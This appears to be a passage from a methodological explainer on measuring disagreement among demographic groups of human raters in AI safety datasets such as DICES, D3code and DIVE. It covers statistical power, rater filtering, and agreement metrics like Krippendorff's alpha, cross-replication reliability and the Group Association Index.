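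The risk would bring almost no benefit in this case, because one Javanese rater can't support a claim about Javanese raters in general. The raters who are easiest to identify have rare combinations of traits, and the data provide the least evidence about those combinations. Merging or withholding very small categories therefore removes little useful information from an audit, but doing the same to large groups would prevent outsiders from checking any claim about how groups differ.

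The risk is also lower when outsiders don't know who took part, as with anonymous workers on a large platform. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting annotator traits for subjective tasks but warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive data that is unnecessary or unsafe to hold.

### DICES, a dataset built for comparing groups

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of chatbot conversations designed for comparing rater groups. All the raters signed a consent form covering the collection of their traits. They reported these traits themselves after finishing the work, and could choose "Prefer not to answer" for any question. The dataset gives ages only as generations.

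Each conversation had at most five turns, in which a person tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and raters judged the chatbot's last response. The chatbot came from Google's LaMDA project, which predates ChatGPT, so the share of unsafe replies can't be used to judge current systems. The study's design is still useful because few other public datasets have so many ratings of the same items.

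The smaller set has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people in the United States. Since everyone rated the same conversations, a difference between two groups can't come from one group getting worse conversations. The larger set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States. These raters saw only part of the set, so comparisons between groups are less direct.

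For the smaller set, Aroyo and colleagues crossed three age bands with four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White) and aimed for equal numbers, about ten raters, in each of the 12 combinations. They came close for ethnicity but not for age, since 56 of the 123 raters belonged to Generation Z, the youngest band. Another category, multiracial, was not in the original plan, and 16 raters identified with it.

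### One "yes" makes a conversation unsafe

Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Any "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". The verdict was "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" only if all 16 answers were "no". By this rule, just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

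The rule is cautious, but it magnifies small errors. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions, and the errors are independent, that rater will label about 15% of safe conversations "unsafe". With the larger set, which has 24 questions, the same error rate would give about 21%. Overall unsafe rates from the two sets are therefore not directly comparable.

The rule can also make a narrow disagreement look broad. If two groups answer 15 of the 16 questions identically but one objects more often to political content, the overall verdicts would make that group look stricter about safety in general. The dataset keeps all 16 answers, so an auditor can check which questions produced a difference.

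### Filtering out unreliable raters

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work and based their results on the other 104. They looked for raters who were suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The median time per conversation was two minutes, and they counted how often each rater took less than half, a third or a quarter of that. At the median pace, 350 conversations take nearly 12 hours, so some raters probably stopped reading carefully.

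Both criteria can also flag sincere raters. Someone who thinks a chatbot's words are never unsafe would label every conversation "safe", and a fast reader would look careless. In this dataset, sincerity is an unlikely explanation for most of the 19, because experts rated about a fifth of the conversations as extremely harmful. On a set of borderline comments, the same filter could remove people who sincerely hold a minority view. Removing raters for disagreeing with the majority would be worse, because it would delete the differences that a rater audit is meant to find.

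The published counts include the removed raters, so a reader can work out who they were.

| Group | Recruited | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 14 |
| Women | 62 | 5 |
| Black | 29 | 6 |
| White | 30 | 5 |
| Asian | 26 | 5 |
| Latino | 22 | 0 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 |

The filter removed 23% of the men and 8% of the women. If men and women were equally likely to fail it, a gap at least this large would occur about 3 times in 100. That is only modest evidence of a real difference, because one can make the same comparison for several traits. The men may have worked less carefully, but a filter that removes one group at nearly three times the rate of another can still change the comparison between them, so an auditor should run the analysis with and without the removed raters.

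Filtering also shrinks groups that were already small. An intersectional group consists of raters who share two or more traits, such as multiracial women of Generation Z. After filtering, the 13 remaining multiracial raters were spread over six combinations of gender and age band, so at least one combination had two or fewer raters.

### Statistical power

Two people are too few to represent a group. How many are enough depends on statistical power, the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for power of at least 80%.

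Card and colleagues give an example in which 65% of all people prefer chatbot B to chatbot A. A study that asks 100 people has a better than 80% chance of finding a statistically significant preference for B, compared with only about 30% for a study that asks 25.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find. With 25 people, the preference counts as significant only if at least 18 choose B, which is 72%. Every such study that correctly detects the preference therefore overstates it. If researchers publish only significant results, the literature will contain inflated differences between rater groups, just as it will between chatbots.

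Card and colleagues estimated the statistical power of typical human evaluations. In the 2019 papers they collected, the most common design had three ratings per item, and 69% of the experiments used 100 items or fewer. They simulated such studies using the variation they had measured between raters and between items in several large datasets. With three raters and 100 items, most simulated studies had too little power unless the two models being compared differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when ratings varied little, detecting a difference of 0.05 took ten or more ratings for each of 100 items.

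### More items or more ratings per item?

A budget of 5,000 ratings covers 1,000 items (N) with five ratings each (K), or 50 items with 100 ratings each. Five ratings are often too few to settle a close case. If 60% of a population would call a response safe, the majority of five random raters will call it unsafe 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for 101 raters. Close cases are common in this kind of data. In the study by Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, about a quarter of the conversations split the 40 raters with 15 to 25 on each side.

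However, more ratings per item mean fewer items. To find the best balance, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated ratings that resemble real ones, because no existing dataset has enough ratings of enough items to test every combination directly.

They started from real datasets with several ratings per item and measured how the items differed in their average rating and in how widely raters disagreed. They could use these patterns to create any number of artificial items with any number of ratings. They then created two artificial models. Model A draws its answers from the same distribution as the human raters, so it is as good as a model can be. Model B does the same with a small distortion. A good study design should therefore detect that A is better.

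For each combination of N and K, they generated ratings thousands of times and compared A's lead over B with the leads they got after mixing the two models' answers at random. This gives a p-value, which is lower when that combination better reveals the true difference.

The best balance between items and ratings per item depended on the scoring method. When the score was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean answer on an item and the raters' mean, adding ratings per item helped more than adding items, up to 100 ratings per item or beyond. With 1,000 items, a significant result took at least 25 ratings per item. When the score was the number of items on which model A came closer to the raters than model B, adding items helped more.

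### Why extra ratings can be worth more than extra items

Absolute error needs so many ratings because chance variation in small samples can hide the difference between models. Suppose ratings of an item run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and model B is off by 0.1 on every item. With five answers per item from each model and five from raters, even the ideal model A misses the raters' mean by about 0.15 on average, by chance, and B misses it by about 0.17. With 100 of each, A's average error falls to about 0.03 and B's to about 0.10.

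With a total of 2,500 ratings, the gap between A and B is about three times its typical chance variation if 500 items get five ratings each. It is nearly seven times that variation if 25 items get 100 ratings each.

But 25 items are enough in this example only because B is worse by the same amount on every item. Real models can be better on some topics and worse on others, and 25 items can't cover the topics that a safety test needs. Homan and colleagues say their simulation does not try to capture the complexity of real models' predictions. Their result therefore shows how many ratings it takes to measure opinion on an item well, but not that 25 items make a good test set.

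### Following each rater across items

Homan and colleagues also treated every rating as independent, as if a new person had given each one. In practice, a strict rater is strict across items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by simulating studies from real ratings with rater identifiers.

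They ran the simulation on the smaller DICES set in two ways. In one, they drew ratings separately for each conversation, so a strict rater might appear in one conversation and not in the next. In the other, they drew one set of raters and used it for every conversation. As before, model A matched the raters, while model B had some of its answers altered at random. The table shows results with 30% of them altered. The budget is the smallest total number of ratings, among those they tried, that gave a significant result.

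| Score | Raters followed across items? | Budget | Best K | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | No | 1,000 | 40 | 0.020 |
| Mean absolute error | Yes | 1,000 | 100 | 0.032 |
| Accuracy against the most common label | No | 5,000 | 40 | 0.019 |
| Accuracy against the most common label | Yes | 5,000 | 40 | 0.045 |

Tracking which rater gave each rating raised the p-values, because a strict rater's effect does not average out as conversations are added, and only adding raters dilutes it. The best K for absolute error therefore rose from 40 to 100. It rose by the same amount for a score that compares whole distributions of labels, but not for accuracy.

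The exact figure of 100 deserves little weight because, above ten ratings per item, Pandita and colleagues tried only multiples of 20 and stopped at 100, so the true optimum could be higher. With 20% of B's answers altered, the best K for absolute error rose only from 80 to 100. A budget of 1,000 ratings, at 100 per item, covers only ten conversations. That is enough to detect random errors in a model's labels but far too few to cover race, politics, medicine and the other subjects in DICES.

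The number of ratings per item in the original dataset also affects the answer. In a collection of social media comments with five ratings each, the best K was often 1. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, its results resembled those from the comments. Drawing repeatedly from the same five people can't show what 50 others would have added, so a dataset with few ratings per item may make extra raters look less useful than they are.

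### Why a translation study found the opposite

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends a single rating per item. The researchers collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations from English into German and Chinese, with three professional translators rating each document, and drew smaller simulated studies from these ratings. They measured stability by how often a repeat study agreed with the first one about every pair of translation systems that had differed significantly. With the total number of ratings fixed, studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per document and half as many documents.

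They wanted to rank systems, and in their recommended design one translator rates every system's version of the same document. A harsh translator then lowers every system's scores but has less effect on their order. Homan and colleagues were instead measuring how closely a model matches the raters' opinions, so they needed enough ratings to establish what those opinions were. When they only counted which model came closer on each item, which is nearer to a ranking, they too found that adding items helped more.

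The studies also differ in their sources of variation. Real translation systems do better on some documents than on others, so a study with few documents may happen to favour one system. In the simulation by Homan and colleagues, model B had no such strengths on particular items, so using few items carried little risk. The translators were also experts with shared training, and the general public can be expected to disagree more about whether a joke is offensive. Riley and colleagues compared only one rating with two. They had only three ratings per document, so they could not test whether 20 or 100 would have been better.

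In a safety evaluation, it makes sense to spend most of the budget on covering more items if the developer wants to know which of two models gives more unsafe answers across many topics. Estimating what share of people would object to a particular answer requires many ratings of that answer.

### Raters per group

Whether a dataset can support a claim about a group depends mainly on how many different people from the group took part, which can't be determined from N or K alone. If the same two women label 10,000 items, their average rating measures very precisely what those two think, but it is a poor measure of what women in general think. Having them label another 10,000 items would not make it a better one.

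Suppose that each rater labels many conversations, and that the share a rater calls unsafe has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across the raters in each group. The table shows the smallest difference between two equally large groups that a study would detect with 80% power.

| Raters in each group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 5 | 35 points |
| 10 | 25 points |
| 25 | 16 points |
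| 100 | 8 points |
| 400 | 4 points |

The 20 points are an assumption, but whatever the value, halving the detectable difference takes four times as many raters. After filtering, the four largest ethnic groups in DICES had 21 to 25 raters each, so under this assumption a comparison of two of them would usually miss a real difference of 10 points. Adding conversations would barely help. With 25 raters per group and a third of verdicts being "unsafe", going from 350 conversations to 3,500 would lower the smallest detectable difference from 16.0 points to 15.9.

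Spreading the same work over more people would help far more. The 123 raters of the smaller DICES set gave 43,050 ratings. If 861 people had labelled 50 conversations each, the total and the 123 ratings per conversation would be the same, but each of the 12 combinations of age and ethnicity would have about 72 people instead of ten. The smallest detectable difference between two combinations would then fall from about 25 points to about 10. Each person would also work for under two hours instead of nearly 12.

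This design is harder to recruit for because it needs 861 raters instead of 123, and 50 conversations per rater give the researchers less material for judging whether a rater is careful. They would also have to assign conversations at random within each group, so that no group got a harsher selection. A team that wants to study individual raters closely would have good reason to prefer the original design.

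Some datasets with few ratings per item have many raters per group. Pei and Jurgens collected only about nine ratings per comment, but their 262 raters included a reasonable number of people from each of the larger groups. D3code, one of the datasets that Pandita and colleagues used, has 4,309 raters in 21 countries, an average of about 205 per country. Such data can show that one group is stricter than another on average, but not how each group would judge a particular comment.

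A claim about how one group views one item needs many ratings of that item from that group. In a DICES conversation that splits raters evenly, the 21 Asian raters would have to differ from the other 83 by about 24 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. An auditor who tested all five ethnic groups on all 350 conversations would run 1,750 such tests, and dozens would probably look significant by chance.

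Adding more raters also doesn't correct a biased pool. If only people who are comfortable with offensive material sign up for a study, a thousand of them will give a precise estimate of how such people rate, rather than how the wider population would. Balanced recruitment doesn't make a sample representative either. Aroyo and colleagues sought equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White raters, which helps in comparing those groups, but the average over all the raters doesn't estimate American opinion.

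Claims about intersectional groups are the hardest to support, because every added trait splits the raters into smaller groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyzes 1,340 conversations, the combined size of the two DICES sets, and finds strong effects for several combinations of traits, including one that involves Indigenous raters and their education. The counts published with DICES don't list Indigenous raters separately, so a reader can't tell from them how many people that effect is based on.

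## How is disagreement between rater groups measured?

Most measures of disagreement between rater groups compare labels item by item, because two groups can label the same share of items "unsafe" and still disagree about every item. For example, if women label only the first of two comments unsafe and men label only the second unsafe, both groups have an unsafe rate of 50% but disagree on both comments.

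### Raw agreement and chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Two raters who label items at random, each choosing "safe" 90% of the time, will agree on 82% of the items on average. If they used both labels equally often, they would agree on only 50%.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

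α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Suppose two raters label ten items. Both say "unsafe" on three, both say "safe" on five, and they disagree on two, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. Together they gave 20 labels, 8 "unsafe" and 12 "safe". Two labels drawn at random from these 20 would differ with probability 2 × (8 × 12) / (20 × 19), or 0.505. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.505, or about 0.60. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

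If both raters say "safe" on eight items and split on the other two, they never agree that an item is unsafe. Raw agreement is still 80%, but only 2 of the 20 labels are "unsafe", so the expected disagreement falls to 0.19 and alpha to about −0.06.

With more than two raters, the observed disagreement is an average over all pairs of raters who labelled the same item, so alpha also works when people label different parts of a dataset. On a five-point scale, the formula can treat a 1 and a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 and a 5.

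One batch of labels can have higher raw agreement than another but a lower alpha. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports a task in which raters looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. The same three people agreed on 74.8% of labels in one batch, with an alpha of 0.324, and on 72.8% in another, with an alpha of 0.381. Alpha was about 0.7 in two comparable batches in which a different person replaced one of the three. The paper attributes this gap to the raters, because the batches did not differ in topic. Replacing one person can therefore change a small group's alpha considerably.

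Many journals expect an agreement score of at least 0.6. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, call fixed thresholds like this unreasonable for subjective tasks, and note that judgments of toxic comments usually score between 0.2 and 0.4. A low score can result from careless raters, vague instructions, difficult items or sincere differences of opinion. Wong et al. suggest having a different pool of raters label the same items to help interpret the score.

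### Agreement between two groups

For that comparison, Wong and colleagues introduced cross-replication reliability, or XRR. It has the same form as alpha, but every pair consists of one rater from each group:

XRR = 1 − (observed disagreement between groups / expected disagreement between groups)

Suppose the two raters from the first example form one group and everyone else forms the other. The two raters called 40% of the items unsafe, and the others call 50% unsafe. A random label from each group would differ half the time. If their labels for the same item differ 40% of the time, XRR is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 0.2. The two raters agree with each other far more than with the others.

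Wong and colleagues tested the measure on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, made by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For "sadness", agreement was 0.51 within Mexico City, 0.52 within Budapest and 0.47 between them, so raters agreed with those in the other city almost as much as with those in their own. For "contentment", agreement was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between them. Raters in each city shared an idea of what contentment looks like, but it didn't match the other city's. An auditor who measured agreement only within each city would not see this difference.

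### The Group Association Index

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, combine the two kinds of agreement into one number, the Group Association Index (GAI):

GAI = in-group agreement / cross-group agreement

Cross-group agreement here means agreement between a group and everyone outside it. In-group agreement is usually measured with alpha and cross-group agreement with XRR, though the framework allows other measures. In the running example, the index is in-group agreement divided by cross-group agreement, 0.60/0.2, or about 3.

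An index of 1 means that members agree with each other about as much as they agree with outsiders, so an auditor can infer little about members' labels from the trait that defines the group. An index above 1 means that members agree more with each other. Below 1, they agree more with outsiders, which may mean that the group contains factions with different views.

A second measure, the Diversity Sensitivity Index, is the highest GAI among the groups that a trait defines. If men score 1.07 and women 0.92, the index for gender is 1.07. Prabhakaran and colleagues propose using it to guide recruitment, so that a team that can't balance its raters on every trait starts with the traits that have the highest values. But the highest of ten uncertain estimates tends to be larger than the highest of two, even when no trait makes any difference. The index therefore tends to be higher for traits, or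 combinations of traits, that divide raters into many small groups.

### Shuffling the raters' traits

A small group can get a high GAI by chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues check for this with a permutation test instead of a standard significance test because one person's labels are not independent of each other. They keep each rater's answers fixed and shuffle the demographic profiles among raters. If the pool has nine White men, each shuffle gives that profile to nine random people. They recalculate the index after every shuffle, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with a more extreme result than the real one. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce a higher GAI than the real group's, the p-value is 0.012.

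Because each person's answers stay together, a strict or careless rater remains so in every shuffle, and the test allows for the chance that such a person ended up in the group by luck. However, the published definition is lenient in one respect, because it counts only the shuffles that fall on the same side of the middle as the real result. For a trait that makes no difference, the p-value will therefore fall below 0.05 about one time in ten instead of one in twenty.

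Testing many groups also produces false alarms, so Prabhakaran and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a different limit for each. With 20 tests, the limit rises in equal steps from 0.0025 for the smallest p-value to 0.05 for the largest. The largest p-value that meets its limit counts as significant, along with every smaller one. The aim is that, on average, no more than 5% of the significant results are false. The researchers report results with and without the correction because they regard their analysis as exploratory and don't want to miss a real difference.

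### Results for DICES

The framework was applied to ratings in the smaller DICES set from the 104 raters who passed the quality filter. The table shows every group whose GAI was significant before correction. "Latine" is a gender-neutral form of Latino.

| Group | Raters | In-group agreement (alpha) | Cross-group agreement (XRR) | GAI | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 | Yes |
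| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 | No |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 | No |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 | No |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 | No |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 | No |

Neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect. The GAI ranged from 0.97 to 1.05 for the three age bands and was 1.07 for men and 0.92 for women. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that recruiters should prioritize combinations of ethnicity and gender, and that age may matter less for this task. They did not test combinations of age and ethnicity, because some of those groups had only two members.

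With 20 groups and the lenient p-value threshold, about two false positives would be expected before correction. Six results were significant, which suggests that some of the differences are real, although the groups overlap, so the results are not independent. Only the result for White men remains significant after correction, and it comes from nine people. The test indicates that nine random members of this pool would be unlikely to score so high, but a different nine White men might have scored much lower.

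The low figure for Asian women could come from a single person. Nine raters form 36 pairs, and each rater is in eight of them (22%) but in only 11% of the pairs between the group and outsiders. One erratic rater therefore lowers in-group agreement about twice as much as cross-group agreement, which lowers the GAI. Because a low GAI can result from either two factions or one careless rater, an auditor should recalculate it with each rater left out in turn.

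### Measures that rank the groups differently

Prabhakaran and colleagues also tried two measures of how a group's votes are distributed. One, plurality size, is the share of the group's raters who choose its most popular label for an item, averaged over all items. If eight of ten raters say "safe", the plurality size for that item is 0.8.

Entropy measures how evenly the labels are spread. It is 0 when everyone gives the same label and highest when all labels are equally common. The researchers subtract the entropy from its maximum so that higher numbers mean more agreement, and they call the result negentropy. With three possible labels, the maximum is about 1.10. A split of eight to two has an entropy of 0.50 and a negentropy of about 0.60, and a split of five to five has a negentropy of about 0.41.

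| Group | Alpha | Plurality size | Negentropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latine | 0.215 | 0.716 | 0.467 |
| Black | 0.193 | 0.705 | 0.411 |
| Multiracial | 0.153 | 0.661 | 0.355 |
| Asian | 0.145 | 0.675 | 0.368 |
| White | 0.145 | 0.744 | 0.498 |

White raters are tied for the lowest alpha but have the highest scores on the other two measures. Aroyo and colleagues reported the same reversal when they published the dataset. The reversal happens because only alpha corrects for some labels being much more common than others. If ten raters each call a random tenth of the conversations unsafe, about 90% of them will choose "safe" on a typical conversation, so plurality size will be high. Alpha will be close to 0 because the raters don't agree about which conversations are unsafe.

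Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the cohesion of White men to their tendency to answer "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often in the data overall. This tendency helps explain their plurality size of 0.835, the highest of any group. It explains their alpha of 0.218 less well, because alpha removes the agreement that such a tendency produces by itself. The researchers suspect that alpha may overcorrect for the common label, and they leave open which measure suits which data.

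The right measure depends on what the auditor wants to know. Plurality size predicts how clear a group's majority vote will be. Alpha measures whether the group's members label the same conversations unsafe.

To compare groups' collective votes, the researchers took each group's most popular label for every conversation and measured how well it matched the most popular label among everyone else, again corrected for chance. The score was 0.80 between men and women. It was only 0.55 between White raters and everyone else, the lowest of the five ethnic groups, and this result remained significant after correction. Yet White raters as a whole had a GAI of 0.91, which was not significant. An auditor who relied on the GAI alone would have missed the ethnic group whose most popular labels differed most from everyone else's.

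### Offensive comments in eight regions

The second dataset, D3code (D3 for short), has 4,309 raters in 21 countries. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) grouped the countries into eight regions and asked the raters to score 4,554 English social media comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (extremely offensive). The researchers chose half of the comments because earlier raters had disagreed about them, 40% because they mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10% for their moral language. Each comment received ratings from at least three people in every region.

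Prabhakaran and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or more as "offensive" and calculated the index for each region. The Sinosphere here means China and culturally related countries.

| Region | Alpha | XRR | GAI | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.361 | After correction |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.307 | After correction |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.222 | After correction |
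| Arab Culture | 0.133 | 0.113 | 1.174 | Before correction only |
| Latin America | 0.129 | 0.112 | 1.152 | Before correction only |
| Oceania | 0.118 | 0.103 | 1.145 | Before correction only |
| Indian Cultural Sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.043 | No |
| Sinosphere | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.002 | No |

Age mattered here, unlike in DICES. GAI was 1.068 for raters aged 18 to 30 and 0.850 for those aged 30 to 50, and both results remained significant after correction. Men and women again showed no significant difference. Five combinations of traits also had significant results after correction: young Western Europeans (1.402), young raters from Sub-Saharan Africa (1.365), North American women (1.314), and raters in the Sinosphere aged 30 to 50 (0.405) and over 50 (2.225).

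These results are more reliable than those for DICES because each region had hundreds of raters. But agreement was very low everywhere. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two raters from Sub-Saharan Africa agreed at 0.142, only slightly better than chance would predict, and a rater from that region and one from elsewhere agreed at 0.104. The index of 1.361 therefore reflects a gap of only 0.038, which does not indicate a strong regional bond. The choice of divisive comments probably lowered all of these figures.

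Davani and colleagues also asked raters to respond to 36 statements about moral values such as care, loyalty and purity. They grouped raters with similar answers into six clusters, without using the raters' labels. One cluster had a GAI of 1.46, higher than any region, and another had a GAI of 0.75. Both results remained significant after correction. The other four clusters had values close to 1. Shared moral values can therefore be more strongly linked to agreement than a shared region is, but this wasn't the case in most of the clusters.

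Davani and colleagues illustrate regional disagreement with comments on which the eight regions split four to four. For example, most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries called a remark about transgender athletes offensive, while most raters in the other four regions did not. Such examples are weak evidence by themselves, because a region's majority on one comment may come from three people, and eight regions voting by coin toss would split four to four on 27% of comments.

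### Where the ratio misleads

Dividing by cross-group agreement makes the index unstable when that agreement is close to zero. The index of 2.225 for raters over 50 in the Sinosphere comes from an alpha of 0.137 and an XRR of 0.061. If XRR had been 0.02 lower, the index would have been about 3.3. The same change would have raised North America's index only from 1.31 to about 1.59. The older Sinosphere raters' XRR was significantly low, but their alpha was not significant. The data therefore support the claim that they agreed unusually little with everyone else, but not that they agreed unusually well with each other.

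The ratio is not meaningful when XRR is negative. In the study of facial expressions, "contentment" is the clearest case of two groups with different standards, but dividing the agreement among Kuala Lumpur raters by their agreement with Mexico City raters gives about −18, which looks like the opposite of a strong group association.

A ratio can also be based on very few comparisons. Raters who described their gender as something other than man or woman had a GAI of 2.172 in D3. Prabhakaran and colleagues discuss this result as significant after correction, but their tables mark it as significant only before correction. There were 41 such raters, and people in D3 labelled separate batches of about 35 comments. If these raters were spread randomly over the roughly 130 batches, only about six pairs of them would have labelled the same comments.

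Subtracting agreement scores avoids these extremes. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of how people label emotions in African American Vernacular English, compares raters from inside and outside the community by the difference in their average agreement. The largest gap was 0.07, for surprise, followed by 0.06 for joy and fear. The overall agreement of 0.32 lets a reader see that these gaps are modest. An auditor who reports a GAI should likewise give the alpha and XRR behind it, so that readers can interpret it.

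A less obvious problem is that the index can rise when a group has the same views as everyone else but applies them more consistently. Wong and colleagues showed that XRR behaves approximately like this:

XRR ≈ ρ × √(agreement within group A × agreement within group B)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two groups' average ratings after a correction for noise. If the groups see the items identically on average, ρ is 1. Dividing group A's agreement by this expression gives

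GAI of group A ≈ (1/ρ) × √(agreement within group A / agreement within group B)

Even when ρ is 1, a group with an alpha of 0.24 has a GAI of about 1.22 if the alpha among everyone else is 0.16. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend dividing XRR by the square root in the first expression to estimate ρ. For "awe" in Mexico City and Budapest, XRR was only 0.08, but agreement within each city was only 0.12, so the corrected figure was 0.69. The cities differed less than the XRR suggests because awe was hard to recognise in both.

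This correction changes the interpretation of some DICES results. Men had an alpha of 0.187, women 0.160, and the XRR between them was 0.175, so the corrected figure is 1.01. The average views of men and women were practically identical, and the men's higher index reflects only their greater agreement with each other. For White men and Latine women, the published tables don't give the agreement among the raters outside each group. If it was about 0.17, close to the typical value for this pool, the corrected figures are about 0.90 for White men and 0.99 for Latine women, though both estimates are rough because the groups are small. White men's views would then have differed somewhat from those of other raters, while Latine women would have seen the conversations much as others did but varied less among themselves.

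### Which way a group leans

Neither alpha nor XRR shows which group is stricter. Both would stay the same if every "safe" and "unsafe" label were swapped. An XRR of 0.2 can also arise in different ways. In the earlier example, the two groups had similar unsafe rates but often chose different items. If instead one group calls 10% of items unsafe and the other calls 50% unsafe, including every item the first group chose, they again disagree on 40% of items, compared with 50% expected by chance. XRR is again 0.2, but the groups now differ only in strictness.

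An auditor therefore needs a separate measure of direction. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) reported both measures for DIVE, a set of 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts that produced them. They recruited nearly equal numbers of people for each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and 637 raters passed their checks. Between 20 and 30 of these raters rated each image.

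Black raters had a GAI of 1.12, Black millennials 1.30, and Black raters of Generation Z 1.39. Among groups defined by one or two traits, only these three results remained significant after correction. To find the direction of disagreement, Rastogi and colleagues estimated the probability that a member of one group would give an image a higher harm score than a member of another group, where 0.5 means no difference. This probability was 0.57 for Black raters against White raters, 0.55 for women against men, and 0.503 for Generation Z against the oldest age band. Black raters therefore tended to see more harm. White men in DICES, who also had a high GAI, leaned towards "safe".

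*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) also reports agreement figures for DIVE, which show that Black raters' high GAI came from low agreement with other groups rather than unusually high agreement among themselves. Their in-group agreement was 0.257, about average for the five ethnic groups, but their cross-group agreement was the lowest, at 0.230.

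Most of the patterns in DICES did not recur in DIVE, where people rated images. White men's GAI was 1.26 in DICES and 1.02 in DIVE, Latine women's was 1.20 and 1.03, and White women's was 0.75 and 1.14. Only Black women scored about the same in both, 1.13 and 1.12, and neither figure was statistically significant after correction. Rating an image is a different task from rating a chatbot's reply, so real group differences may well vary between them. But DICES had only 4 to 16 people in each combination of ethnicity and gender, compared with around 60 in DIVE, so chance is also a plausible explanation for some of the DICES results. Either way, an auditor shouldn't assume that a group that stood out in one dataset will stand out in another.

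### Polarization

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, argue that agreement scores are unsuitable for finding minority views, and measure polarization instead. If opinion has a single centre, a bar chart of how many raters gave each score should have bars that get shorter on both sides of the tallest one. Their measure is the largest rise between neighbouring bars, moving away from the tallest, divided by the tallest bar's height. For example, if four raters give a comment 1, one gives it 2, nobody gives it 3, one gives it 4 and four give it 5, the largest rise is from one rater to four, so polarization is 3/4, or 0.75.

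If gender explains the split, polarization should fall when the auditor measures it separately for men and women. In a simulated example, it was 0.62 for all raters, 0.37 among men and 0.10 among women. But dividing raters into smaller groups can change the figure by chance, so Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos compare each real group with random groups of the same size.

They also warn against combining ratings of different comments, because opposite splits can cancel out, as with the two comments at the start of this section. This is a strong objection to comparing groups by their overall averages, but it doesn't apply to XRR, which compares ratings of the same item.

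For the question about racial bias in the smaller DICES set, the method identified Asian raters (0.066) and Black raters (−0.043) as standing out, on a scale from −1 to 1. These values are small and hard to interpret. Under the published formula, a positive value means that a group is more divided internally than a random group, but according to the accompanying explanation, it means that the group disagrees with outsiders. An auditor should therefore check the ratings themselves to see in which direction each group differs.

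### Whether higher scores mean greater severity

When Prabhakaran and colleagues reduced the five-point ratings in D3 to "offensive" or "not offensive", they lost information about how groups use the rest of the scale. One group may give a 4 only to items that are much worse than those it gives a 3, while another may use 3 and 4 interchangeably. Mishra and colleagues propose two measures of how strongly a group's scores respond to severity.

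Nobody can observe severity directly, so both measures need a reference that marks items as safe or unsafe. This reference can come from experts who follow written guidelines, or from crowd raters outside the group under study.

The first measure, monotonic precision area, checks whether images are more likely to be labelled unsafe in the reference with each step up a group's rating scale. Suppose the reference labels are unsafe for 10% of the images a group scores 0, 20% of those it scores 1, and 30%, 60% and 80% of those it scores 2, 3 and 4. The method compares each score's percentage with the highest percentage reached up to each lower score. It adds up the differences, as fractions, and divides by the largest possible total, which is 6 on this scale. The result is 0.60. If the percentages were 10, 40, 40, 40 and 80, so that scores of 1, 2 and 3 all meant the same, the result would be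 about 0.47.

The other measure, weighted recall area, is the probability that the group gave a strictly higher score to an item labeled unsafe in the reference than to one labeled safe.

Mishra and colleagues simulated raters to show that the two measures capture different things. When the simulated raters lowered many of their scores, weighted recall area fell, but the order of the items and monotonic precision area hardly changed. When the raters gave 0 to most items and a random higher score to severe ones, monotonic precision area fell sharply and weighted recall area barely changed. Standard rank correlations behaved like weighted recall area, so they would also miss raters whose higher scores were random.

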